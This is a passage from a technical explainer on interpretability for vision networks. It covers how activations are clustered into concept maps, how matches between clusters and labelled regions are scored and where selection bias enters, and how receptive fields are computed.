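With $K = 2$, one centre starts at the top right vector, (0, 1), and the other at the bottom right vector, (1, 0). The squared distance from the top left vector to the first centre is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$, and to the second it is $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.80$, so top left joins top right. By the same calculation, bottom left joins bottom right. The centres move to the averages of their members, (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3). Every vector is still nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 0.40. The map has one colour in the top half and another in the bottom half.

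Without the division by length, k-means groups the same four vectors differently, putting top left with bottom left, around the centre (7, 7), and top right with bottom right, around (1, 1). The boundary then runs from top to bottom instead of across. Clustering the raw vectors separates strong responses from weak ones, while clustering the normalised vectors separates different patterns of response. Both differences are real, but they support different statements about the network, and the coloured map alone doesn't show which one it is based on. The result can also depend on the starting centres. When k-means starts from top left and top right, the normalised version stops with three positions in one cluster and a total squared distance of 0.43.

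K-means can run on one image or on many together. Cluster numbers from a single image have no meaning outside it. When k-means runs on many images together, similar vectors get the same number whichever image they come from, so one can look through a collection of photographs and see what cluster 8 covers in each.

### Cluster 8

For the bird example, Boubekki and colleagues prepared the activations of ResNet-18's blocks 2, 3 and 4 in this way but replaced k-means with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's rule, it merges the pair that adds least to the k-means total, so it has the same objective as k-means but needs no random starting centres. However, it cannot undo a merger. On the four-position map, it would first join the two left-hand positions, which are closest together, and would end with the inferior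 split of three positions and one. It also cannot assign new vectors to its clusters, so Boubekki and colleagues trained a classifier that places a new vector according to the clusters of its nearest neighbours. They clustered the training images of birds according to their earlier paper, but the 800 test images according to their later one.

Cluster 2, like cluster 1, covered backgrounds, and cluster 3 seemed to follow vertical edges. Cluster 8 was the mixture of heads, eyes, tails, long feathers and watermarks. In the pictures the papers show, the cluster 8 region also had a counterpart when the researchers clustered the image alone into five groups, so pooling the photographs did not create it.

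Boubekki and colleagues interpret this mixture as a set of high-level bird concepts, but it may reflect only fine detail, and the weighting of the layers makes that at least as likely. If block 2 contributes most of the distance, the clusters mainly reflect the middle of the network, where activations respond more to local patterns than to whole objects. Clustering block 4 separately would help decide between the two explanations. If the watermark left the cluster and the heads and tails stayed, that would support the high-level interpretation.

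The earlier paper, by Boubekki and colleagues, also checked whether saliency maps pointed to Cluster 8 by averaging five kinds of map over each cluster. For correctly classified test images, three of the five gave Cluster 8 the highest average. The other two favoured Cluster 4 and Cluster 10, which covers patterned feathers. For wrongly classified images, two of the three still ranked Cluster 8 first. The third, RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the prediction, ranked another cluster first. This only weakly supports the use claim, since the result depends on the saliency method.

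### A descriptor for every pixel

ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors) also joins activations from several layers, but at the image's resolution. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method enlarges each chosen layer's feature map to the size of the image, then joins all the values at each pixel into one list, called the pixel's local aggregated descriptor. The values from early layers reflect edges and colours close to the pixel, while those from late layers reflect a wider area.

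These descriptors take up a lot of memory. If one joined the outputs of ResNet-50's four blocks, each descriptor would have 3,840 numbers, and a single image 224 pixels on a side would need about 770 megabytes. ECLAD therefore uses minibatch k-means, which computes descriptors for a few images at a time and adjusts the centres after each batch. A pixel belongs to a concept if its descriptor is nearest to that concept's centre, so ECLAD can produce a mask for any new image. To show what a concept covers, it displays the image

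$$(1-\lambda)\, m \odot x + \lambda x ,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Pixels inside the mask keep their brightness, and the rest fade to the fraction $\lambda$.

Fine outlines in these masks must come from the early layers, because neighbouring pixels have almost identical values in an enlarged late layer. The balance between layers therefore matters here too. Layers with larger values or more channels count for more in the distance unless the user rescales them first. NAVE's divisions address this same imbalance.

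Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied ECLAD to networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre reinforcements and solar modules. They report that the concepts fell on the visual cues that a human expert would use. They also note that if the photographs of faulty textiles had different lighting or contained a particular marker, the network could learn that difference instead of the gap or fold. A concept mask over the marker would reveal the problem immediately. Reliance on lighting would be harder to spot, because a mask over the faulty area would look right whether the vectors encoded the fault or its lighting.

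### Similarities from every layer

NAVE and ECLAD both require the user to choose layers. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023) avoid this choice in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways* by using every attention layer of a network at once. They measure how similar the positions are within each layer, rather than joining the vectors, and look for a grouping that fits all the layers as well as possible.

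Their method builds on spectral clustering. For $N$ positions, a matrix $A$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns records the similarity $A_{ij}$ of every pair. One can picture the positions as points joined by links of these strengths. Spectral clustering looks for balanced groups whose separation cuts only weak links, and it finds them by solving

$$(D - A)X = \lambda D X ,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each position's total link strength. The solutions with the smallest $\lambda$ give each position a few new coordinates, and positions with strong links get similar ones. K-means then sorts the positions by these coordinates. Ordinary k-means might divide a sky that fades from deep blue to white. Spectral clustering can keep it whole, because each patch resembles the next one even though the two ends differ.

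In a transformer, the attention step provides a natural measure of similarity. Each token produces three vectors, called its query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in. For layer $l$, Zhang and colleagues therefore use

$$A_l = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_l K_l^\top}{\sqrt{d_l}}\right),$$

where the rows of $Q_l$ and $K_l$ are the queries and keys and $d_l$ is their length in numbers. They look for a coordinate $x$ that suits all the layers:

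$$\max_x \; \operatorname*{mean}_l \left[\, g(x)^\top D_l^{-1} A_l\, g(x) \,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^\top x = 1 ,$$

and they ask each further coordinate to be perpendicular to the others. The function $g$ resizes the coordinate to the grid of layer $l$. Multiplying by $D_l^{-1}A_l$ replaces each position's value with a weighted average over the positions linked to it. The expression is large when this averaging changes little, which means that linked positions already have similar values in most of the layers. An exact solution for all layers would require an enormous matrix, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with about 2,000 steps of gradient descent for each image. K-means then divides the positions into between 2 and 10 groups, depending on which number separates them best.

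They compared their regions with those from the final layer alone on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined 20 kinds of objects. They matched each region to the label it overlapped most, then scored the match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, so a score of 1 is perfect agreement. The networks are all vision transformers, but they differ in training. DINO is trained to give similar vectors to different views of one image, CLIP to match images with captions, and MAE to fill in hidden patches.

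| Network | K-means, final layer | Spectral clustering, final layer | Zhang and colleagues' method, all attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

K-means on the final layer works well for DINO but much worse for CLIP and MAE. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to only DINO's training producing final-layer vectors that clearly separate objects. A poor map from CLIP's final layer doesn't show that CLIP fails to distinguish the objects, because its other layers can give a better one.

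The comparison changes the clustering method as well as adding layers, so it does not isolate the effect of the added layers. For MAE, switching from k-means to spectral clustering on the same final layer raises the score from 0.48 to 0.62, more than half of the total gain. For CLIP, the same switch lowers the score. Including every layer is not always best. On 200 test images, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, scored 0.75 with all 16 attention layers and 0.80 with only the last six.

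#### Regions by content or by place

The choice of vectors within a layer can matter as much as the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues extended their method to whole collections of images and ran it on Stable Diffusion twice, first comparing queries with keys and then values with values. Comparing values grouped positions by kind of object, such as people, vehicles or trees, while comparing queries with keys grouped them largely by location in the image. In street scenes, the queries and keys separated buildings on the left from buildings on the right.

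Two tests with labels supported this difference. On a collection of everyday scenes with 27 categories, groups from value vectors scored 25.4 out of 100 for agreement with the labels, while those from queries and keys scored 12.4. When Zhang and colleagues split each category into a left and a right half, the order reversed, with 5.1 for values and 10.1 for queries and keys. A cluster that covers the sky in every photograph could therefore encode "top of the picture" instead of "sky". Photographs with the sky in an unusual place, such as a reflection in a lake, would help to tell the two apart.

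#### One clustering for several networks

*AlignedCut* also uses spectral clustering but treats each position at each layer as a separate point. With 1,000 images, 197 tokens per image, 12 layers and three networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), this gives about 7 million points. Vectors from different layers and networks are not directly comparable, because channel 5 in one does not correspond to channel 5 in another. The method therefore learns a linear map from each layer into a common space, training these maps to predict brain scans of a person looking at the same photographs.

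The groups change with depth. In CLIP, objects separate from their backgrounds at layer 4, where a dog, a shark and a person all fall in the same group. Groups for particular categories are clearest at layers 9 and 10. Someone who clustered layer 4 and looked only at pictures of dogs could therefore easily mistake an "object" cluster for a "dog" cluster. The common space may also affect the groups. Agreement with labelled objects fell after the alignment until the researchers added a training term that preserved the original grouping.

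### Allowing groups to overlap

K-means assigns each position to exactly one cluster, but a position in a late layer may cover a wingtip, some sky and a branch. Other methods describe a vector $x$ as a mixture of several patterns:

$$x \approx \sum_k z_k\, d_k ,$$

where $d_k$ is a pattern of activations and $z_k$ is its strength at that position. K-means is the special case in which one $z_k$ equals 1, all the others equal 0, and the patterns are the cluster centres.

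Principal component analysis (PCA) describes activations using perpendicular patterns whose strengths can be positive or negative. Researchers often use it to colour the output of DINO and DINOv2. When Boubekki and colleagues compared it with k-means, the two gave similar maps with three patterns or clusters. Beyond six, the PCA maps hardly changed, while k-means kept dividing the scene into smaller parts. Part of this difference may come from how they drew the PCA maps. They assigned each position to the pattern with the largest absolute strength, which puts strongly positive and strongly negative positions in the same region even though they lie at opposite ends of the pattern. PCA also sometimes does better than k-means, as with the small DINOv2 network, where its regions matched labelled objects more often.

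#### Non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation requires all strengths and patterns to be zero or positive. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the activation vectors, it looks for two smaller matrices,

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \lVert V - ZP \rVert^2 ,$$

with the strengths in $Z$ and the patterns in the rows of $P$. Because a pattern can only add to the result and never cancel another, the patterns tend to resemble parts. The original vectors of the four-position map fit exactly with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Top left then has strengths 6 and 8, bottom left 8 and 6, and the two right-hand positions have one pattern each. Where k-means had to choose between a horizontal and a vertical boundary, factorisation gives two overlapping heat maps that keep both the strength and the mixture. It suits convolutional layers whose last step sets negative values to zero. A transformer's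 tokens contain negative values, so they need some adjustment first.

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) applies this to a network's late activations. Boubekki and colleagues included it in their bird comparison and criticised its concepts as inconsistent, partly because several overlapped at the edge of a hummingbird picture. But CRAFT is designed to allow overlap, so overlap is not an error. The researchers also drew regions using only the values above the 90th percentile of each heat map. This keeps about a tenth of the values however much of the image the concept covers, so it can make regions look fragmented even when the heat map is smooth.

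#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much larger set of patterns and uses only a few of them for each vector. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 16,384 patterns on the final layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer whose tokens have 1,024 numbers. It computes the strengths $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as

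$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec} ,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ come from training, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the patterns. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k .$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more strengths to zero. Stevens and colleagues also tried a nested version, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the vector from the first few patterns alone as well as from longer lists. This makes the early patterns general and the later ones more specific.

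They tested the patterns on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 labelled kinds of objects and surfaces. For each class, they chose the single pattern whose strength best predicted the class and calculated its average precision, which is high only if the pattern is stronger on nearly all patches of the class than on other patches. The Matryoshka autoencoder averaged 0.319, an ordinary one 0.313, PCA 0.093 and k-means 0.031. The k-means cluster that best predicted "person" was active on roads. Only 2.6 per cent of classes had a k-means cluster with an average precision of at least 0.3, compared with 45 per cent for the Matryoshka autoencoder.

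On another measure the two methods were almost equal. Among the 16 patches where a pattern was strongest, 79.5 per cent belonged to the right class for k-means and 80.8 per cent for the Matryoshka autoencoder. The number of clusters probably explains the contrast between the two measures. K-means also had 16,384 clusters, more than 100 for each class, so a cluster could be pure and still contain only a small fraction of the class's patches. Each patch belongs to just one k-means cluster, so patches in narrow clusters can't also form a broad one. In the Matryoshka autoencoder an average of 6.5 patterns were active on each patch, so a broad pattern and several narrow ones could coexist. Stevens and colleagues varied the number of PCA components but not the number of clusters. Their result is strong evidence against using k-means with thousands of clusters to find one detector per class, but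 it is only weak evidence about NAVE with five or ten.

They also trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on 56,300 pictures of fish and compared its patterns with ten labelled body parts. The average precision rose to 0.610, with clear patterns for heads, eyes and dorsal fins. Parts that appeared in more patches were easier to recover. The fish pictures resemble one another far more than the scenes in ADE20K do, so varied photographs may not give such clean parts.

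Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tested whether the pixels under an active token are what activates the pattern, which ADE20K's labels cannot show. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP's layers and traced each pattern's activation back through the network to the image. For a pattern they named "Despair", the strongest token lay over irrelevant background, while the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Another pattern was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but its traces led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

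To check the traces, Kim and colleagues started with a blank image and restored its patches one at a time. The pattern's activation generally returned sooner when they followed the trace's order than when they began with the patches of the most active tokens. Their evidence comes from autoencoders, but k-means on the same tokens would colour the same irrelevant piece of background, because self-attention moves information between tokens before they are grouped.

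The groups also depend on which vectors are clustered. K-means adds up distances over all positions, so large areas of sky and grass attract cluster centres. In the bird example, they took two of the ten clusters. Kim and colleagues draw one vector from each image and are more likely to pick vectors that contribute more to the network's output. This leaves more groups for what affects the answer, but the groups poorly reflect everything else the network represents, including backgrounds that it distinguishes but rarely uses.

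## How is the match between a cluster and a region scored?

Boubekki and colleagues judged by eye that cluster 8 falls mostly on birds' heads and eyes. Two people can disagree about "mostly", and they can easily overlook heads that the cluster misses when looking at a page of coloured maps. A score replaces this judgement with a number. It requires a second mask marking the heads, made by an annotator or a segmentation model, and a rule for comparing it with the cluster's mask. The score can test only the claim about where the cluster lies, not what its vectors encode.

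### Four scores from one overlap

Suppose a layer's grid has 8 by 8 positions, or 64 cells. A bird's head covers 16 of them, a cluster covers 20, and 12 cells belong to both. The cluster therefore includes 8 cells outside the head and misses 4 cells of it. If $C$ is the set of cells in the cluster and $R$ the set in the region, the usual scores are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C \cup R|}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,|C \cap R|}{|C| + |R|}.$$

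Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area the two masks cover together, here 12/24 or 0.5. Precision is the share of the cluster that lies on the head, 12/20 or 0.6. Recall is the share of the head that the cluster covers, 12/16 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 24/36 or 0.67.

Precision and recall can each be perfect for a poor map. A cluster of one cell on the beak has a precision of 1, and a cluster that fills the whole picture has a recall of 1. IoU and F1 fall in both cases. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the two are tied together by

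$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}},$$

so they always rank individual matches in the same order. Averages over several images can still differ. A cluster with an IoU of 0.5 in each of two images has an average F1 of 0.67, while one with IoUs of 0 and 1 has the same average IoU but an average F1 of 0.5.

The grid also limits the score. In ResNet-50's last layer, each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. If a 20-by-20-pixel head lies inside one position, the best possible cluster is that single position, and its IoU with the head, measured in pixels, is 400/1,024, or 0.39. A low IoU for a small part may therefore result from the layer's low resolution rather than a mistake in the clustering.

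#### What chance would give

The head covers 16 of the grid's 64 cells, so if the cluster's 20 cells were scattered at random, the expected overlap would be $20 \times 16 / 64 = 5$ cells, for an IoU of about 0.16. The actual overlap is 12 cells, well above chance.

A randomly placed cluster scores much higher on a large region than on a small one. Suppose the sky covers 48 cells and a cluster also covers 48. Random placement gives an overlap of 36 cells on average, which corresponds to an IoU of 36/60, or 0.6. An IoU of 0.5 would therefore be good evidence that a cluster matches the head, but it would be below chance for the sky.

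Random scattering is also an easy baseline to beat. Photographers tend to put the animal near the middle of the frame, so a cluster that always covered the middle would overlap with many heads without responding to any of them. A stricter baseline compares the cluster map of one photograph with the head mask of another, which keeps the usual size, shape and position of both but removes any link between them.

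The choice of photographs also matters. If every scored photograph contains a bird, the score does not test whether the cluster also appears in photographs without one. Bau and colleagues avoided this by adding up the overlap and the total area over the whole collection, so that activity in photographs without the object lowers the score.

### Choosing the segment with the answer in hand

K-means returns numbered clusters without names, so someone has to decide which cluster to compare with the head. Picking the cluster that overlaps the head most is easiest, but it uses the head's true location to select what gets scored.

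Boubekki and colleagues did this when they tested NAVE on locating objects. They used three collections of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects: VOC07 and VOC12 (two editions of PASCAL VOC) and COCO20k. They took the output of the last block of a small vision transformer trained with DINO and used k-means to divide each photograph into five clusters. They drew boxes for the resulting segments and kept the box with the largest IoU with the true box. A photograph counted as a success if that IoU was above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of successes.

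| Method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| NAVE | 62.7 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| CONE-SHAP | 51.6 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| SLIC | 43.1 | 46.0 | 38.5 |

This rule inflates the scores because each photograph has several chances to pass. If five boxes each had an independent 15 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 56 per cent of the time. Segments of the same photograph aren't independent, so the true effect will differ, but it can be large.

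SLIC is therefore the fair comparison, since it doesn't use the network and Boubekki and colleagues chose its best segment by the same rule. It scored 43.1 on VOC07 from colour and favourable selection alone (an untrained network scored about the same, 45.2), so the evidence for NAVE is the further gain of 19.6 points. CONE-SHAP, which uses k-means to group SLIC's segments by their activations, also had its best cluster chosen by this rule, and from more candidates. Boubekki and colleagues used ten clusters for it because that scored better than the recommended number, but it still scored 11 points lower than NAVE.

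The comparison with TokenCut is less informative. TokenCut looks for objects without labels, so it must choose a box before that box is compared with the true one. Its scores come from its own paper. Even with the advantage of the selection rule, NAVE scores lower than TokenCut on both editions of PASCAL VOC and only slightly higher on COCO20k. These results can't establish Boubekki and colleagues' claim that NAVE's scores are on par with those of the best methods for locating objects.

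How the box is drawn matters as much as the method. Boubekki and colleagues made the more cautious choice of a small inner box, centred on the middle of the segment's area, over the smallest box that encloses the whole segment. With an enclosing box, a thin segment that follows a bird's outline would get a nearly perfect box without covering the bird. Using enclosing boxes raises NAVE's score on VOC07 from 62.7 to 74.3, which would put it ahead of TokenCut.

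#### A selection rule that favours whole objects

A true box surrounds the whole object, so a segment that covers a bird's head perfectly will usually fail the test. A network that separates heads, wings and tails could score worse than one that only separates birds from sky. This may explain why, of two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the small one scored 68.7 on VOC07 and the larger one only 44.1, about the same as SLIC. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the larger network may divide objects into smaller concepts, or may have learned spurious ones, but the test can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

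Zhang and colleagues also used the true labels for their scores, which they call oracle scores, but these are biased in a different way. They gave each region the label it overlapped most, so several regions could share a label, and dividing a bird into head and body did not lower the score. Finer divisions tend to raise the score, and one region per pixel would make it perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal numbers of regions, and theirs still scored highest.

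When clusters span a whole collection of images, the investigator has to pair them with labels, and the pairing rule can change the ranking of methods. On street scenes with 27 categories, Zhang and colleagues' clusters scored 16.2 out of 100 with a greedy rule, close to the 16.6 of STEGO, an earlier method for segmenting images without labels. With Hungarian matching, which finds the best one-to-one pairing overall, their score fell to 11.4 and STEGO's rose to 18.2.

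One way to remove the selection bias is to choose the cluster on half of the photographs and score it on the other half. This requires clustering all the photographs together, as in the bird example, so it would not have worked in NAVE's object test, where k-means ran on each photograph separately. That test supports the claim that most photographs contain some segment that roughly matches an object, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked out the segment without the true box.

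### Combinations of labels

Cluster 8 mixes several body parts with watermarks, so no single label can match it well. Bau and colleagues had the same difficulty when they gave each individual channel one label. In 2020 Mu and Andreas introduced compositional explanations, which describe a channel by a logical formula such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They combine the masks of the formula's terms cell by cell to get a mask for the whole formula. They then search for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the channel's activity.

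In the 64-cell example, "head" has an IoU of 0.5 with the cluster. Suppose the bird's tail covers 6 other cells, 5 of them in the cluster. The formula "head OR tail" covers 22 cells and shares 17 with the cluster, so its IoU is 17/25, or 0.68.

Longer formulas can also raise the score without being right. A term added with OR increases the IoU whenever the share of its new cells that lie in the cluster is above

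$$\frac{\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

At an IoU of 0.5, the new term needs a third of its cells in the cluster, but at 0.08 it needs only 7.4 per cent. When the match is weak to begin with, almost any common object that sometimes appears under the active area can therefore be added to the formula.

#### Masks from a segmentation model

The method needs a mask for every concept in every image. Until recently, annotators usually made these masks, so the formulas could only use the concepts in a few labelled collections. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the annotators with open-vocabulary segmentation models. The user lists concepts in words, and the model (CAT-Seg in the main experiments) assigns one of them to each pixel. The user can also supply several lists, for example one for species and another for body parts, so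 that the same pixel can be labelled both "bird" and "wing".

The procedure then describes one channel at a time. It enlarges the channel's grids to the size of the masks and uses k-means to sort the activation values into five ranges. This k-means step groups single numbers, unlike NAVE's, which groups whole vectors. For each range, a yes-or-no mask marks the positions where the channel's value falls within it. The later steps don't depend on how this mask was made, so the same search could describe cluster 8.

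The procedure uses a beam search because trying every formula would take too long. With 150 concepts and three ways of joining them (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 30 million ways to write a chain of three terms. The search scores all the single concepts, keeps the best five, extends each with every concept in all three ways, and again keeps the best five. It stops at three terms and returns the best formula of any length. This produces fewer than 5,000 candidates, and the search skips many of them after calculating an upper limit for their IoU from boxes drawn around and inside the regions.

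La Rosa and Gilpin first applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise kinds of places. They used images from ADE20K, which includes annotators' masks, so they could run the search with both sets of masks. Precision in the table is the share of the active area that lies inside the formula's mask, and recall is the share of the formula's mask that is active.

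| Activation range | IoU, annotators' masks | IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Precision, CAT-Seg | Recall, CAT-Seg | Labels shared by the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.327 | 0.376 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.188 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.266 | 0.155 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 | 56% |

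The model's masks gave formulas with about the same IoU as the annotators' masks, and the two versions also scored similarly on six other sets of annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that changing the masks does not noticeably lower the quality of the explanations. But the scores are low. In the strongest range, which people usually look at when they name a channel, an average of about a fifth of the active area lies inside the formula's mask, and about a seventh of the mask is active, though channels differ widely. New images would probably give lower scores, because the search chose each formula for its IoU on the same images used to calculate the reported score.

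The weakest range has the highest IoU, but its formulas are often the least informative. La Rosa and Gilpin note that when the search finds no real alignment in this range, it tends to return the same formulas, with terms such as "building" or "person". Chance could explain the high scores if weak activations cover large areas, as in the example of the sky. A proper comparison of the ranges would require the chance level for each.

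In the strongest range, the two sets of masks led to different labels almost half the time, at nearly equal IoU. Some of this comes from segmentation errors, but more often the two lists of labels categorize things differently. One channel was labeled a "CD player" detector using the annotators' masks and a "video player" detector using the model's. Some channels responded to a visual pattern that neither list had a word for, so each search returned a different object that showed the pattern. A formula is the best description available from the user's list, and its score doesn't show whether a description outside that list would fit better.

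Users can add missing words to the list of terms. The formula for one channel contained "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, though the channel's active areas looked more like shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added suitable terms and ran the search again, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. This is a sensible way to find a better name, but each round selects a formula using the same images, so the final formula again needs to be tested on images that weren't used to choose it.

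#### Birds, pool tables and people's ratings

The second experiment used 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. La Rosa and Gilpin treated the bird photographs as having no annotators' masks and compared three substitutes. The first was ADE20K's scenes and masks. Some channels then matched "pool table" (IoU 0.328) or "car" (0.22), which are irrelevant to the bird classes. These labels may correctly describe where the channels activate in ADE20K's scenes, but they don't help explain how the network recognises birds.

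The second substitute was a segmentation model whose fixed vocabulary included "bird" but not the names of species or parts. In the strongest range, its formulas had a precision of 0.674 but a recall of only 0.033. A mask for "bird" covers most of the places where a channel is strongly active because the photographs show birds, but the channel is active on only a small part of the bird, so the IoU was only 0.029. The open-vocabulary masks had a lower precision (0.188) but a higher recall (0.131) and IoU (0.077).

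La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the fixed vocabulary got the highest rating for alignment, 3.83 against 3.32 for the open vocabulary, but the open vocabulary was rated much higher for relevance to the task (4.30 against 2.59). La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the good alignment rating to the label "bird", which is hard for a non-expert to fault because the places where raters saw the channel was active did contain a bird.

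### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues examined this problem for 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to judge a description of a unit. They start with an imaginary unit that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right description is "pet". "Animal" fits just as well if one looks only at the active pictures, because they all show animals. "Dog" fits just as well if one looks only at pictures of dogs, because the unit is active on all of them.

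They turn this into two tests that any score should pass. The missing-labels test deletes each of the correct concept's labels with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests, because the altered labels describe the unit less well.

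In the 64-cell example, deleting half the labels leaves a head of 8 cells, and the cluster covers 6 of them on average. Doubling the labels adds 16 cells outside the head, and on average 2.7 of these fall in the cluster.

| Score | Correct labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

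Precision fails the extra-labels test because it rises when the labels get worse, and recall fails the missing-labels test because it stays the same when half the labels disappear.

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" relative to the table. They treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so the share of the active area that fits the label is recall in their paper and precision in the table. Both conventions are in use, so a reader has to check which mask is in the denominator to know what "recall" means.

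The tests covered units from image and language networks in eight settings, and simulated units whose activity matched a concept exactly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the units in every test. The five scores that passed were IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU, for example, fell for 93.6 per cent of real units when labels were missing and for 99.8 per cent when there were extra labels.

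Most of the failures involved rare concepts. Plain accuracy, the share of cells on which the two masks agree, is 52/64 or 0.81 in the example. If the same head and cluster lay in a grid of 6,400 cells, accuracy would be 0.998, and deleting half the labels would lower it by only 0.0006, because nearly all of the agreement would come from cells in neither mask. Oikarinen and colleagues required a drop of at least 0.001, so accuracy would fail their test.

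#### Looking only at the strongest activations

The most common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This measures the share of active images that contain the concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and the table above calls precision. Some studies ask about a whole group of images at once, which measures nearly the same thing. In the extra-labels test, this score did not fall for any real unit. A page of convincing bird heads has the same weakness. It doesn't show how many heads the cluster misses, so the cluster could respond to only one kind of head, or its name could be far too broad.

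Scoring only a pattern's strongest patches can hide large differences between methods. On ADE20K, Stevens and colleagues found that k-means nearly matched the Matryoshka autoencoder on each pattern's 16 strongest patches but fell far behind on average precision, which also counts missed patches.

Researchers look at the strongest activations because only a few images then need labels, whereas IoU requires a label for every image or pixel. A common compromise is to take half the sample from the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full data, but it fails the extra-labels test with this sampling because strong activations are still heavily over-represented. Oikarinen and colleagues say that a statistical correction for the uneven sampling can prevent this failure.

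Correlation has an advantage over IoU when regions differ in size, because for two yes-or-no masks it is zero whenever the overlap equals the chance level, whether that is 5 cells for the head or 36 for the sky. The correlation between the cluster and the head is 0.54. Correlation can also use the strength of an activation, which IoU discards. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score separated right descriptions from wrong ones, using units with known functions, mainly in networks' final layers. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while IoU and F1 scored 0.81. Units in the middle of a network may behave differently.

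Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both tests as a minimum requirement. The tests alter the labels but keep the images, so they can't detect a poor choice of images. IoU passes both tests, but it matched a bird network's channels to pool tables.

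## Does a position in a hidden layer stand for the same position in the image?

A cluster could have an IoU of 1 with the birds' heads and still contain vectors that the network computed mostly from the sky. IoU compares two masks, and the cluster's mask records only where its vectors sit in the grid. People who read an overlay usually also assume the source claim, that a vector lying over the beak depends on the beak's pixels. Whether this is true depends on which pixels can affect the vector and how strongly each one does.

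### The receptive field

In a convolutional network, the receptive field of a position is the area of the image whose pixels can affect its vector. Its size follows from the network's design alone. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate it by starting from one position in the last layer, $L$, and working back to the image. Let $r_l$ be the width of the area in layer $l$ that feeds into this position, counted in grid positions. Then $r_L = 1$ and

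$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_l$ is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. The last step gives $r_0$, the width of the field in pixels. Solving the recursion gives the same result in one line:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by one less than its filter's width, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. The table shows this calculation for three layers. ResNet-50 starts the same way, apart from some filters one position wide, which add nothing to the field.

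| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Pixels added | Field after this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 |

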